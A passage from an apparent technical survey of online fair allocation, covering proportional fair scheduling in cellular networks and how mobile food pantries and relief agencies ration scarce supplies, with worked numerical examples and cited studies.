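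The objection is weaker for egalitarian welfare, because a 1/2-approximation guarantees every agent at least half of the highest achievable minimum utility. With a ratio of $1/n$ and 50 agents, however, the guarantee is only 2% of that minimum.

Defenders of competitive ratios can reply that vanishing regret is often unattainable. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (2020) switches from regret to competitive ratios for adversarial arrivals because regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The impossibility proof by Si Salem and colleagues supports this choice. Their policy avoids the problem by restricting the adversary. Its benchmark can also be poor, as the example of ten agents with random wants shows.

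Some of the proofs establish more than the ratio. Huang and colleagues show that, for 50 agents, no other allocation could multiply the agents' utilities by more than 7.9 on average, so at most two in five agents could get more than 20 times as much utility under any other single allocation. This guarantee is loose, but it limits how many agents the allocator can neglect, which a guarantee on the geometric mean alone does not.

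An alternative is to give each agent a guarantee directly. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) judges rules on each agent's fair share and on envy between every pair of agents, instead of comparing total welfare with the best allocation in hindsight.

*Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) covers both regret and competitive ratios with one measure, the worst-case gap between a fraction $c$ of the best hindsight welfare and the welfare that a policy achieves. With $c=1$ this is regret, and a policy has a competitive ratio of at least $c$ if the gap is never positive. In the paper's model, each arriving quantity can go to only some of the recipients. Water-filling is a form of greedy correction that uses no forecast and tops up whichever eligible recipients have the least. It minimizes the worst-case gap among online policies for every $c$ and for a large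 class of welfare measures.

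## When correcting past totals is enough

Cellular networks routinely rely on greedy correction. A base station has data waiting for many phones and divides time into short slots. In an early Qualcomm system, each slot lasted 1.67 milliseconds and went to one phone. The rate at which a phone can receive data changes as it moves, because copies of the signal arrive by several paths and reinforce or cancel one another, an effect called fading. The base station has each phone's rate for the next slot but not for the distant future. Always serving the phone with the highest rate would deliver the most data in total, but phones far from the mast might get nothing.

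### The proportional fair rule

The usual solution is proportional fair scheduling. Let $r_i$ be the rate that user $i$ could get in the coming slot and $\theta_i$ the user's average throughput so far, meaning the data received per slot. The base station serves the user with the largest ratio

$$\frac{r_i}{\theta_i}$$

and then updates every user's average:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,\theta_i+\varepsilon x_i ,$$

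where $x_i$ is $r_i$ for the user it served and zero for everyone else. The step size $\varepsilon$ determines how fast old slots fade from the average. Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, use $\varepsilon=0.0001$ in their simulations, which gives a memory of about ten seconds at 1,000 slots per second. They also add a small constant to each $\theta_i$ in the ratio, so that the rule still makes sense when the averages are near zero.

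Each choice is a step uphill on the sum of the logarithms of the averages, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. For small $\varepsilon$, serving user $k$ changes that sum by approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{\varepsilon\,(x_i-\theta_i)}{\theta_i}=\varepsilon\left(\frac{r_k}{\theta_k}-n\right)$$

for $n$ users, so the largest ratio gives the largest increase. This is the same comparison that PACE makes between an item's value and an agent's total, except that recent slots count for more.

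Suppose user A is near the mast and can receive 12 units in a good slot and 6 in a bad one, while user B can receive 4 or 2. Their averages start at 6 and 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

| Slot | Rates of A and B | Averages before the slot | Ratios | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 2 | 6.00 and 2.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 12 and 2 | 6.60 and 1.80 | 1.82 and 1.11 | A |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 7.14 and 1.62 | 0.84 and 2.47 | B |
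| 4 | 6 and 4 | 6.43 and 1.86 | 0.93 and 2.15 | B |
| 5 | 12 and 4 | 5.78 and 2.07 | 2.07 and 1.93 | A |
| 6 | 12 and 4 | 6.41 and 1.86 | 1.87 and 2.14 | B |
| 7 | 6 and 2 | 5.76 and 2.08 | 1.04 and 0.96 | A |
| 8 | 6 and 2 | 5.79 and 1.87 | 1.04 and 1.07 | B |

A is faster in every slot, but B gets half of them. When only one user has a good slot, that user gets it, and otherwise they take turns. A receives 42 units in total and B receives 14. If they had alternated, starting with A, they would have received 36 and 12. No other assignment of these eight slots gives a higher product of totals, though it helped that the starting averages were close to the right values.

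The benefit of serving people at their peaks grows with the number of users. Kushner and Whiting work out the case in which users' signals fade independently in a standard pattern (Rayleigh fading) and rates are proportional to signal quality. With $n$ users, each gets $1/n$ of the slots in the long run but receives

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

times their own average rate. Two users with average rates of 572 and 128 bits per slot therefore receive 429 and 96, instead of the 286 and 64 they would get by alternating blindly. With ten users, each receives almost three times as much as under blind rotation.

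Judging each slot by itself would fail here, as it did with Alice and Bob's desserts. In an example from *A Converse Result on Convergence Time for Opportunistic Wireless Scheduling* (Neely, 2020), a scheduler can choose in every slot between giving one user 20 units and giving the other 19. A scheduler that ignores the past never serves the second user. The proportional fair rule serves them about equally often, so they average 10 and 9.5 units per slot.

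### Why looking ahead adds nothing in the long run

Kushner and Whiting prove that the averages settle at the same point wherever they start, and that no other policy can settle at a point with a higher sum of logarithms. They assume that the pattern of rates is stable over time, that every user always has data waiting, and that $\varepsilon$ is close to zero (or that the scheduler uses a plain average over a long period). The rates need not be independent from slot to slot. In *On the Asymptotic Optimality of the Gradient Scheduling Algorithm* (2005), Stolyar proves a similar result for general concave utility functions, in a model where the scheduler may serve several users at once. The scheduler picks the option with the largest weighted sum of rates, weighting each user by the slope of the utility function at the current averages.

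A scheduler that knew the whole future could not do better in this limit. Over a long period, each combination of rates occurs with a fixed frequency, so the scheduler can only choose how to divide the slots of each kind. Knowing when each combination will occur doesn't let it reach any other averages. If the four combinations in the table are equally common, the best plan gives A every slot with rates of 12 and 2, gives B every slot with rates of 6 and 4, and splits the rest.

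We still need to show that the greedy rule finds the best point in that set. *Optimal Convergence and Adaptation for Utility Optimal Opportunistic Scheduling* (Neely, 2017) gives a short argument for this when rates are drawn independently in each slot. Let $F$ be the utility function, $\theta$ the current averages and $x^\star$ the best achievable averages.

1. Because $F$ is concave, moving from $\theta$ towards $x^\star$ initially raises utility at a rate at least as large as the gap $F(x^\star)-F(\theta)$.
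2. The greedy rule picks the option with the steepest increase in every slot, so on average it raises utility at least as fast as a policy that aims for $x^\star$.
3. Each slot therefore closes at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expected gap, apart from an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ due to the curvature of $F$.

The gap shrinks to order $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 1,000 slots per second, half the initial gap disappears in about seven seconds. The argument holds only for utility functions whose slope changes smoothly, so Neely replaces $\log x$, which is infinitely steep at zero, with functions such as $\log(1+\beta x)$.

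With a plain running average instead of the smoothed one, the gap after $T$ slots is at most of order $\log T/T$. Neely (2020) proves that no scheduler can guarantee that the gap shrinks faster if it starts without knowing how often each combination of rates occurs. The delay comes from having to learn those frequencies. A scheduler that knew them from the start could choose the right shares at once, so knowing them helps early on but not in the limit.

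The same theory covers options that never change, as in the mobile clinic example. Greedy egalitarian correction left the clinic halfway between two villages, where each gets a benefit of 0.4, instead of placing it in one village for a benefit of 1 there. If both villages have the same positive average $\theta$, the gradient rule scores the halfway point at $0.8/\theta$ and either village at $1/\theta$, so it immediately starts alternating between the villages.

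Max-min fairness itself has no well-defined slope where two users are tied. The method in Neely's earlier paper handles this by keeping a running debt to each user instead of an average. The debt grows by a target amount in each slot and falls by whatever the user receives, and the scheduler serves the user with the largest product of debt and current rate. Its guaranteed convergence is slower, taking on the order of $1/\delta^2$ slots to come within $\delta$ of the best utility. For a related rule with differentiable utilities, Chen, Low and Doyle prove in *On Asymptotic Optimality of Dual Scheduling Algorithm In A Generalized Switch* that the long-run shortfall is at most proportional to the step size.

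Correcting past totals can therefore replace planning under four conditions. The same kinds of options must recur at stable frequencies, and the period must be long enough for the averages to settle. The objective must be a concave function of those averages, and today's choice must not change tomorrow's options. The scheduler then uses past totals to reach the same weights that a planner would calculate from the frequencies. The adversarial utilities of the previous section violate the first condition. The two-item example in which greedy correction failed violates the first two.

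### Short horizons

When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the averages barely change over the next few slots, so a plan for ten slots splits into ten separate choices that the ordinary rule already makes correctly. Forecasts become useful when the memory is short enough for one slot to change the averages noticeably.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the averages of A and B are 6 and 2.05. Both rates are at their peaks, 12 for A and 4 for B, but B's rate will drop to 2 in the next slot while A's stays at 12. The ordinary rule compares the ratios of rate to average, which are 2.00 for A and 1.95 for B, and serves A. It serves A again in the next slot, so the averages end at 7.14 and 1.66, with a product of 11.9. A scheduler that has advance information about the drop serves B first and A second, for averages of 6.06 and 2.02 and a product of 12.2. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, serving A twice would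 be the better choice, because B would have thousands of slots to catch up.

*Channel Predictive Proportional Fair Scheduling* (Bang, Ekman and Gesbert, 2008) describes a scheduler that predicts every user's rate for the next ten slots and looks for the sequence of users that would leave the highest sum of logarithms. It carries out only the first step, then updates the forecasts and plans again, so an error about a distant slot does little harm. With 15 users and 11 slots, more than eight trillion sequences are possible, so the scheduler starts from its previous plan and improves it one slot at a time. In the simulations, this took about 20 small adjustments per slot.

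Bang and colleagues simulated 15 users moving at walking pace and found that forecasts raised total throughput by up to 20%. The gain was largest when the averages had a short memory, around 100 slots, and smaller when it was around 1,000. Equality between users, measured over windows of various lengths, was almost the same with and without forecasts. With the short memory, forecasts also raised the throughput that a user could count on in 99% of windows, for all but the shortest windows. They conclude that forecasts matter little when the scheduler has a long time to achieve fairness.

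Their users all had equally good signals on average, so the gain came from better timing, not from helping people with poor reception. The forecasts were also good, with an error of about 1% ten slots ahead by a standard measure. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that predictions are reasonably accurate up to about a quarter of a wavelength, and a phone at walking pace moves only a tenth of a wavelength in ten slots. At ten times that speed, it would move a whole wavelength, which is beyond that range.

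Even a scheduler with a long memory must predict signals a few milliseconds ahead, because the phones' reports are slightly out of date when it acts on them. Shirani-Mehr, Liu and Caire (2008), in *Channel State Prediction, Feedback and Scheduling for a Multiuser MIMO-OFDM Downlink*, find that one method predicts the signals of fairly fast-moving users well, but every method they tried fails for some fast-moving users whose signals arrive from a narrow range of directions. They adjust the proportional fair rule to account for how predictable each user is, and the adjusted rule does much better than the standard one when predictions contain errors.

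### Signals that change along a route

When a car drives towards a mast, its signal improves over many seconds, so the signal's past average predicts its future strength poorly. *Exploiting Mobility in Proportional Fair Cellular Scheduling* identifies this as the weakness of a rule that is optimal when rates follow a stable pattern and the period is unlimited.

Suppose a parked phone can always receive 10 units per slot. A phone in a car can receive 2 units per slot for the first 100 slots and 10 per slot for the next 100, then leaves the area.

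| Scheduler | Parked phone | Phone in the car | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fair, very short memory | 1,000 | 600 | 600,000 |
| Proportional fair, full memory | 800 | 800 | 640,000 |
| Planner who knows the route | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A scheduler with a very short memory splits the slots evenly throughout. One with full memory also splits the first half evenly, which gives the parked phone 500 units and the phone in the car 100, and then favours the car's phone until their totals are equal. Both schedulers spend 50 slots sending data to the car's phone at a fifth of the rate it will soon have. The planner serves only the parked phone at first and only the car's phone afterwards, and neither phone gets less data than under the other schedulers.

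The plan is risky for the car, which gets nothing if it turns off after 100 slots. Either greedy scheduler would have given it 100 units by then.

Researchers designed the (PF)²S scheduler for this situation. It predicts rates from maps of signal quality. *An algorithm for improved proportional-fair utility for vehicular users* describes a successor that also better predicts how much service each user will get. Service depends on other users as well as the rate, because a car with an excellent signal ahead may have to share the mast with ten other cars. The successor estimates the future allocation by solving a simplified version of the whole planning problem. In simulations, it achieved higher utility than both (PF)²S and the standard rule.

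Unexpected changes cause a different problem, because a long memory can make the scheduler slow to adapt. Neely points out that if the pattern of rates changes after 1,000 slots, a plain running average may need a million slots before data from before the change stops mattering. The smoothed average discounts old data faster, but raising $\varepsilon$ to speed this up also widens the permanent gap from the best utility. To guarantee a gap of order $\delta$, the scheduler needs $\varepsilon$ of order $\delta$ and takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ slots to reach that gap, both at the start and after every change.

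### Users who come and go

New users have no past throughput, so the scheduler must give them a starting average. Kushner and Whiting warn that a newcomer who starts at zero will take slots even when their signal is very poor. They recommend starting from an estimate of the newcomer's eventual throughput.

Suppose a phone with a constant rate of 10 has been alone, so its average is 10, and a second phone with the same rate joins. If the newcomer's average starts at zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the scheduler serves only the newcomer until the two averages meet, which takes about 6,900 slots, or about seven seconds. If the newcomer instead starts at 5, its eventual average, the first phone still gets nothing for about four seconds, because its own average of 10 is out of date. If the scheduler also reset that average to 5, the phones would alternate from the start.

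Connected users may have no data waiting for a while. Kushner and Whiting extend the rule by considering only users with data waiting and freezing a user's average while their queue is empty. A user whose queue was empty for a minute therefore gets no extra priority later to make up for it. Kushner and Whiting report that their main results still hold with this change when data arrives at random.

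People downloading a file may care more about when it finishes than about their average throughput. Suppose two phones each need 100 units, and the phone being served receives 10 per slot. Alternating between them completes the downloads after slots 19 and 20. Serving one phone first completes them after slots 10 and 20, so one download finishes nine slots sooner and the other no later. Proportional fairness does not favor this schedule because it treats every user as though their demand never ends.

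Forecasts can also be less necessary when mobile users download finite files. *Opportunistic gains of mobility in cellular data networks* (2015) finds that mobility improves performance even when the scheduler is fair and ignores signal quality, because users are more likely to receive their data when they are near a base station. Schedulers that use signal quality increase this benefit.

### Guaranteed minimum rates

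The proportional fair rule doesn't guarantee anyone a particular throughput. If the four combinations of rates in the table are equally common, the long-run average throughput is 5.25 for A and 1.75 for B. An operator that has promised B an average of 2 must change the rule.

Kumar and Sundaresan (2024), in *Utility Optimal Scheduling with a Slow Time-Scale Index-Bias for Achieving Rate Guarantees*, do this by adding a bias $\nu_i$ to the weight of each user with a guarantee. With logarithmic utility, the scheduler serves the user with the largest

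$$r_i\left(\frac1{\theta_i}+\nu_i\right).$$

A user's bias rises while their average is below the guarantee and falls while it is above, but never drops below zero. The right bias for B is 1/6. B then averages 2 and A averages 4.5, so A gives up 0.75 for B to gain 0.25.

The scheduler can still find this value from a record of past shortfalls, without a forecast. Kumar and Sundaresan update the bias more slowly than the averages and base it on the smoothed throughput instead of the latest slot's rate. In their simulations, the throughputs settle close to the best ones that satisfy the guarantees, and the bias fluctuates less than in an earlier method that updates both at the same speed. *Optimal Utility Based Multi-User Throughput Allocation subject to Throughput Constraints* presents an older algorithm that uses counters to enforce both minimum and maximum rates. If its throughputs converge,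 they provably converge to the best ones within those limits.

These guarantees apply to long-run averages, so a user may still have a bad few seconds. They also have to be feasible. B could average only 3 even with every slot, so if the operator had promised 4, B's bias would keep rising until B got every slot and A got none. Greedy correction doesn't detect this in advance, so the operator has to estimate what the network can deliver before making the promise. Kumar and Sundaresan suggest using the biases for this purpose, since a high bias shows that a guarantee takes a lot away from the other users and can help an operator decide what to charge and whether to accept another customer.

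## How much to hold back for people who have not yet arrived

A mobile food pantry leaves the depot with a fixed load, serves whoever is waiting at each stop and drives on. Unlike a base station, which can correct an imbalance because it is still serving the same phones a moment later, the pantry can't make up for a small portion. The allocator knows the stock but not the recipients, which is the reverse of dividing items that arrive one at a time among known recipients. The main decision at each stop is how much food to keep on the truck.

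### Giving too much and saving too much

Suppose a truck carries 300 boxes to three sites, and each site will need either 50 or 150 boxes with equal probability. The expected total need equals the truck's load. A site's fill rate is the fraction of its need that it receives.

If the driver meets every request in full, the third site gets nothing whenever the first two both need 150 boxes, which happens one day in four. The driver could prevent this by giving each site two thirds of its request, because 300 boxes cover two thirds of the largest possible total. But if every site needs only 50, the truck returns with 200 boxes even though the sites are 50 short in total.

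Two other rules lie between these extremes. One gives each site six sevenths of its request, which is the best fixed fraction in this example. The other splits the load between the current site and later ones in proportion to present need and expected future need. The last two sites are expected to need 200 boxes in total, so if the first needs 150, it gets 150/350 of the load, or about 129 boxes.

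| Rule | Expected fill rate of the worst-served site | Lowest possible fill rate | Average number of boxes left that a site still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet every request | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds of each request | 0.67 | 0.67 | 62.5 |
| Six sevenths of each request | 0.79 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Proportional to expected need | 0.81 | 0.46 | 5 |
| Hindsight | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |

Meeting every request therefore does as badly as saving for the worst case on the measure in the first column. No rule can exceed 0.82 without advance information, and the proportional rule comes very close to that limit. Most of the remaining gap between the proportional rule and an allocation made with hindsight comes from not knowing the later requests.

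### The fair portion in hindsight

The Food Bank of the Southern Tier in New York State runs a mobile pantry of this kind. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Fair Allocation*, used its operations as the model for their theory. In their simplest case, one kind of food is on the truck and a person's utility is the amount they receive. If the truck starts with $B$ units and $N_t$ people turn up at stop $t$, for a total of $N$ over $T$ stops, the fair portion in hindsight is

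$$X^{\text{opt}}=\frac BN .$$

No other allocation both prevents envy and empties the truck. When there are several foods and people's tastes differ, the fair allocation is defined as the one that maximizes Nash welfare across everyone.

The operator can't reliably hit this target even on a route with two stops. Suppose the truck has six meals, one person is at the first stop, and either one or two people will be at the second. The fair portion is three meals each if the second stop has one person and two each if it has two, but the operator has to serve the first person before knowing which.

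Sinclair and colleagues therefore measure how far a policy falls short in three ways, where $X_t$ is the portion each person gets at stop $t$:

- Envy is the largest difference between two portions, $\max_{t,t'}(X_{t'}-X_t)$.
- Counterfactual envy is the largest distance from the hindsight portion, $\max_t|X_t-B/N|$.
- Waste is the food left at the end, $B-\sum_t N_tX_t$.

Any one of these is a poor guide by itself, because a driver can avoid envy by giving nobody anything and avoid waste by emptying the truck at the first stop. They also reject guarantees that hold only on average, because one meal for certain and a one-in-ten chance of ten meals have the same expected value.

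### Two portion sizes and a reserve

Their policy, Guarded-Hope, uses a small portion and a large one. With a single kind of food it works as follows:

1. Before setting out, the operator estimates the largest number of people likely to come, which is the expected number plus a safety margin. Dividing the load by this number gives the small portion, $\underline X$.
2. The operator chooses how much envy $L$ to allow. The large portion, $\overline X$, is the small portion plus $L$.
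3. At each stop, the operator adds the cost of large portions for everybody present to the cost of small portions for the largest number of people likely to come later.
4. If the stock covers this sum, everybody present gets the large portion. Otherwise they get the small one.
5. If attendance has exceeded the safety margin and the stock doesn't even cover small portions for those present, they share what is left equally.

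With $B_t$ as the stock on arrival at stop $t$ and $m_t$ as the safety margin for later stops, the test for a large portion is

$$B_t\ \ge\ \overline X N_t+\underline X\left(\mathbb E[N_{>t}]+m_t\right).$$

Suppose the truck has 2,500 meals for 100 stops. The operator expects 25 people at each stop, with a standard deviation of 5, and sets the margin at two standard deviations of the number of people still to come. For the whole route, the margin is 100 people, so the small portion is 2,500/2,600, or 0.96 meals per person. If $L$ is 0.1, the large portion is 1.06.

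Now suppose exactly 25 people come to every stop, so the fair portion turns out to be one meal. The first five stops get small portions because the reserve has to cover nearly the whole route. The margin shrinks as the remaining route gets shorter, and the sixth stop is the first to get a large portion. In all, 34 stops get large portions, 23 of them in the second half of the route.

| Envy allowed | Stops with large portions | Meals left |
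|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 62 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 6 |

Allowing envy of 0.05 meals saves 77 meals, while raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 saves only five more. A real operator would want a margin wider than two standard deviations, because the reserve must be large enough at every stop, not just on average.

### Why less envy means more waste

Sinclair and colleagues prove that any policy that very probably keeps envy below $L$ must, with a fixed positive probability, waste an amount of order at least

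$$\min\left\{\sqrt T,\ \frac1L\right\}.$$

Guarded-Hope matches this bound with high probability, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The reason is easiest to see near the end of the route. With $r$ stops to go, the number of people still to come is uncertain by about $\sqrt r$. The operator must keep enough food to give them all small portions even if many come. If few come, there is a surplus of order $\sqrt r$, but the operator can give away only about $rL$ of it without exceeding the envy limit. The amount left undistributed, $\sqrt r-rL$, is largest when $r=1/(4L^2)$, where it equals $1/(4L)$. If $L$ is so small that this $r$ exceeds the route's $T$ stops, the amount left undistributed is of order $\sqrt T$.

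No policy can reliably keep counterfactual envy below order $1/\sqrt T$. Total attendance varies by about $\sqrt T$, so the fair portion is uncertain by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$ when the first person is served. If the operator knew the total number of people, $N$, in advance, it could give everyone exactly $B/N$, even without knowing how they would be spread over the stops.

The waste also shrinks as a share of the load as the route gets longer. In the example, 96 meals are about 4% of the truck's contents. With 10,000 stops and the same two-standard-deviation margin, giving everyone the small portion would leave about 0.4% unused. An operator with a long route and steady attendance can therefore give equal portions with little waste, and envy is worth tolerating mainly on short routes or when attendance is erratic.

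### Simulations on food-bank data

The food bank serves 70 sites of very different sizes. Average attendance per visit was 25.9 (standard deviation 3.3) at a senior living complex in Ithaca and 314.6 (standard deviation 57.3) in the town of Avoca. A reserve for Avoca alone has to allow for more uncertainty than a reserve for the whole 100-stop route in the example above.

Sinclair and colleagues picked sites at random and drew each site's attendance from a normal distribution with its 2019 mean and variance. They had no records of individual visits, so the simulations can't capture a bad month that affects every site. One version of the simulation has a single food, while the other has cereal, pasta, prepared meals, rice and meat, and divides people into vegetarians, omnivores and those who want only prepared food.

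Guarded-Hope wasted less than a policy that always gives small portions. Allowing more envy reduced its waste further but moved portions further from what would have been ideal in hindsight. Two policies that plan as if future attendance will equal its average wasted the least, because they hand out everything left at the last stop. People there may then get far more or far less than people elsewhere.

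These simulations support the theory's main prediction, but an operator can't decide from them alone how much envy to accept. That depends on whether the food bank can use the leftovers. Canned soup can go on the next truck, which makes the waste much less serious than it is in the model.

### Stock that spoils or comes in again

Fresh food is a harder case. Suppose a pantry has 100 units for ten people today and ten tomorrow, and 80 of the units will spoil tonight. Tomorrow's visitors can get at most two units each, because only 20 will last, even though an equal split of the whole stock would be five each. Perfect equality therefore limits today's visitors to two each and lets 60 units spoil. Giving today's visitors eight each would waste nothing and leave tomorrow's visitors no worse off.

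*Online Fair Allocation of Perishable Resources* (2024) finds that fairness can require portions well below the proportional share when food spoils. If spoilage times are uncertain, the operator also can't trade envy for efficiency as freely as with canned goods. The paper suggests that food banks consider these limits when deciding which perishable donations to accept.

Regular donations make the tradeoff much less severe. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) studies a warehouse with limited storage that buys extra food when it runs out and discards what doesn't fit. If everybody always gets the average donation per person, the cost of shortages and overflows is of order $1/M$, where $M$ is the storage capacity. If the warehouse gives slightly larger portions when stock is high and slightly smaller ones when it is low, with a difference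 of $\Delta$ between them, the cost falls exponentially in $\Delta M$.

A simple random walk shows why. If a warehouse has room for 20 units and its stock is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit each day, it is empty or full 9.5% of the time. If the stock instead moves towards the half-full level with probability 0.3 and away from it with probability 0.2, this falls to 0.7%. With room for 40 units, the two figures are 4.9% and 0.01%. Allowing a little envy keeps the stock away from both limits. This isn't possible for a truck with a fixed load, because its stock only falls.

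### Maximizing the lowest fill rate

Equal portions make less sense when recipients are hospitals or agencies of different sizes. In a 2014 paper on supplying food agencies in Chicago, Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz proposed maximizing the expected fill rate of the worst-served site instead. *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies*, by Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel, describes their methods in detail.

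The optimal policy is computed backwards from the last stop, by finding the allocation with the best expected result for every combination of remaining stock, current demand and lowest fill rate so far. The table of combinations soon becomes very large. With 21 sites, Hojny and colleagues needed about two hours on 24 processor threads and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

Lien and his co-authors therefore also proposed a shortcut that looks only one stop ahead. It sets aside stock for the current and next sites based on their average demand, then divides it between them, with an adjustment for uncertainty when their median demands differ. With 300 boxes and three sites of equal average demand, the first two sites share 200. If the first needs 150 and the median demand at both is 100, the first gets 150/(150 + 100) of the 200, or 120 boxes. No site except the last may then get a higher fill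 rate than the lowest so far.

Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands*, object that max-min objectives can be unstable. If the first site has very high demand and gets a fill rate of 20%, for example, giving later sites more than 20% does not improve the plain max-min objective, even when there is plenty of food on the truck.

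### The proportional rule and its guarantee

Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, analyse the proportional rule from the opening example. If $s_i$ is the remaining stock, $d_i$ the present demand and $\mu_{i+1}$ the expected total of all later demands given what has happened so far, the fill rate of recipient $i$ is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{s_i}{d_i+\mu_{i+1}}\right).$$

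Unlike the optimal policy, the proportional rule needs only a forecast of average demand. Demands may be correlated in any way, which matters in a pandemic or a hurricane, where one bad report is often followed by more.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit one, two or three towns, in order. Each town it hits needs 100 units, and the relief agency has 150. At the first town, the agency expects to need 100 more units later, so the proportional rule gives that town half the stock, or 75. If the storm continues, the second town gets 50, and the third gets 25. The lowest fill rate is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on where the storm stops, for an average of 0.5.

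No other rule can do better here. The agency could give the first town 100 units, the second 50 and the third nothing, but the average lowest fill rate would still be 0.5. With hindsight, the agency could raise that average to 0.75. Manshadi and colleagues use a longer version of this example to show that no policy can guarantee more than $1/\log(n+1)$ of the hindsight result for $n$ recipients.

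They therefore compare each policy with the fill rate that would be possible if total demand were always equal to its average. When average demand equals supply, the hardest case, the proportional rule guarantees

$$1-\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

of that fill rate. This is 60% for four recipients and approaches 50% as their number grows. They prove that no policy can guarantee more, whatever the average demand.

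The guarantee applies to the expected fill rate of whichever recipient does worst on the day. Another measure is the lowest of the recipients' individual expected fill rates. If a coin toss gives one of two sites everything it needs and the other nothing, the first measure is 0 and the second is 0.5. The proportional rule also has the best possible guarantee on the second measure. When average demand equals supply, that guarantee is 75%, regardless of the number of recipients.

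A variant of the rule caps each fill rate at the lowest so far. It does at least as well as the original for the worst-off recipient, and in the three-site example it closes the small gap between the proportional rule and the optimum. But late recipients systematically do worse under the variant, so Manshadi and colleagues prefer the original.

### Fixed fractions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government gave states a fixed percentage of the medical supplies they were estimated to need. Such a rule is easy to explain, but it can't respond to new information. Manshadi and colleagues show that when average demand equals supply, the best fixed percentage guarantees only 41%.

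The best fixed percentage does better when total demand is predictable. If the standard deviation of total demand is less than about 30% of its mean, the best fixed percentage has a higher guarantee than the proportional rule has for large numbers of recipients. But a higher guarantee doesn't always mean a better result. In the three-site example, the standard deviation is 29% of the mean, and the proportional rule still beats the best fixed percentage, 0.81 to 0.79.

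The difference was much larger in a simulated epidemic. Manshadi and colleagues modelled four places in a line, with infections spreading from one to the next, and treated each place's peak number of infections as its demand. Supply equalled mean total demand, and the standard deviation of total demand was 66% of that mean. They then repeated the test with forecasts that were about 25% too high or too low.

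| Policy | Correct forecast | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Policy calculated backwards from the last stop | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Best fixed fraction | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
| Hindsight | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

The figures are average lowest fill rates, scaled by the fill rate possible with average demand, which is 1 here. With a correct forecast, the best fixed fraction was 1, which amounts to first come, first served. When the forecast was too high, that fraction fell to 0.49, which left 22% of the supply unused even though some places still needed it.

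The backward calculation is hardly better than the proportional rule when the forecast is right, and it does worse when the forecast is too low. It then gives early places too much and sometimes leaves a later one with almost nothing. This is good evidence for the proportional rule, but the test was small, with only four places.

### A larger comparison

Hojny and colleagues tested these policies with up to 21 sites in 1,800 settings, running 250 simulations of each. Demands were independent, so early sites gave no information about later ones. They also added a policy of their own that fixes an amount $x_i$ for each site before the truck leaves. A linear program chooses the amounts to maximize the expected lowest fill rate,

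$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \mathbb E\left[\min_i \frac{x_i}{d_i}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\le s .$$

Sites with the same demand distribution get the same amount, wherever they are on the route. The results below are for 21 sites. Supply is scarce when it is half or three quarters of average demand, and balanced when it equals average demand.

| Policy | Scarce: expected lowest fill rate | Scarce: lowest expected fill rate | Balanced: expected lowest fill rate | Balanced: lowest expected fill rate |
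|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the worst-served site | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Same, but ignoring sites already served | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Looking one stop ahead | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Proportional rule | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Fixed amounts | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

For the worst-served site, the proportional rule reaches 99.8% of the optimum when supply exceeds average demand, 96% when supply is balanced, and 91% when it is scarce. Careful calculation is therefore most valuable when supply is scarce, as it usually is for a food bank.

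The one-stop shortcut falls behind as the route gets longer. With balanced supply, its expected lowest fill rate drops from 0.70 with 14 sites to 0.64 with 21. Its two measures are also nearly equal, which means the same site is almost always among the worst served. This happens because the shortcut's cap prevents fill rates from rising again before the last stop.

A policy that ignores the sites already served does slightly worse than the optimum for the worst-served site on a given day, but raises the lowest expected fill rate from 0.85 to 0.92 when supply is balanced. Nobody can go back and help an early site that did badly, so holding later sites down to its level only gives them less food. This policy seems better for a truck that repeats its route every week, because a different site may be unlucky each time.

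When supply is scarce, the site with the lowest expected fill rate does better under fixed amounts than under the other rules. Fixed amounts also make a site's place on the route much less important. But they are by far the worst rule for whichever site has the lowest fill rate on a given day. With 21 sites, one will usually need much more than its fixed amount, while food set aside for a site with low demand goes unused. Hojny and colleagues also tried recalculating the amounts after every stop on routes of 14 or 15 sites. This raised the expected lowest fill rate under scarcity from about 0.24 to 0.41, but the proportional rule reached 0.47.

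When supply is scarce, most of the policies do best for the worst-served site if the operator first visits the sites whose demand varies most relative to their size. The operator then learns about the largest surprises while it still has food to respond with. Changing the route could therefore let the operator hold back less food without changing the allocation rule.

All of these policies assume that agencies report their demand truthfully. If a larger request brings a larger share, agencies have a reason to exaggerate. Manshadi and colleagues argue that exaggeration is less of a problem in emergencies, where officials can verify needs and punish false claims.

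### Recipients who arrive and stay

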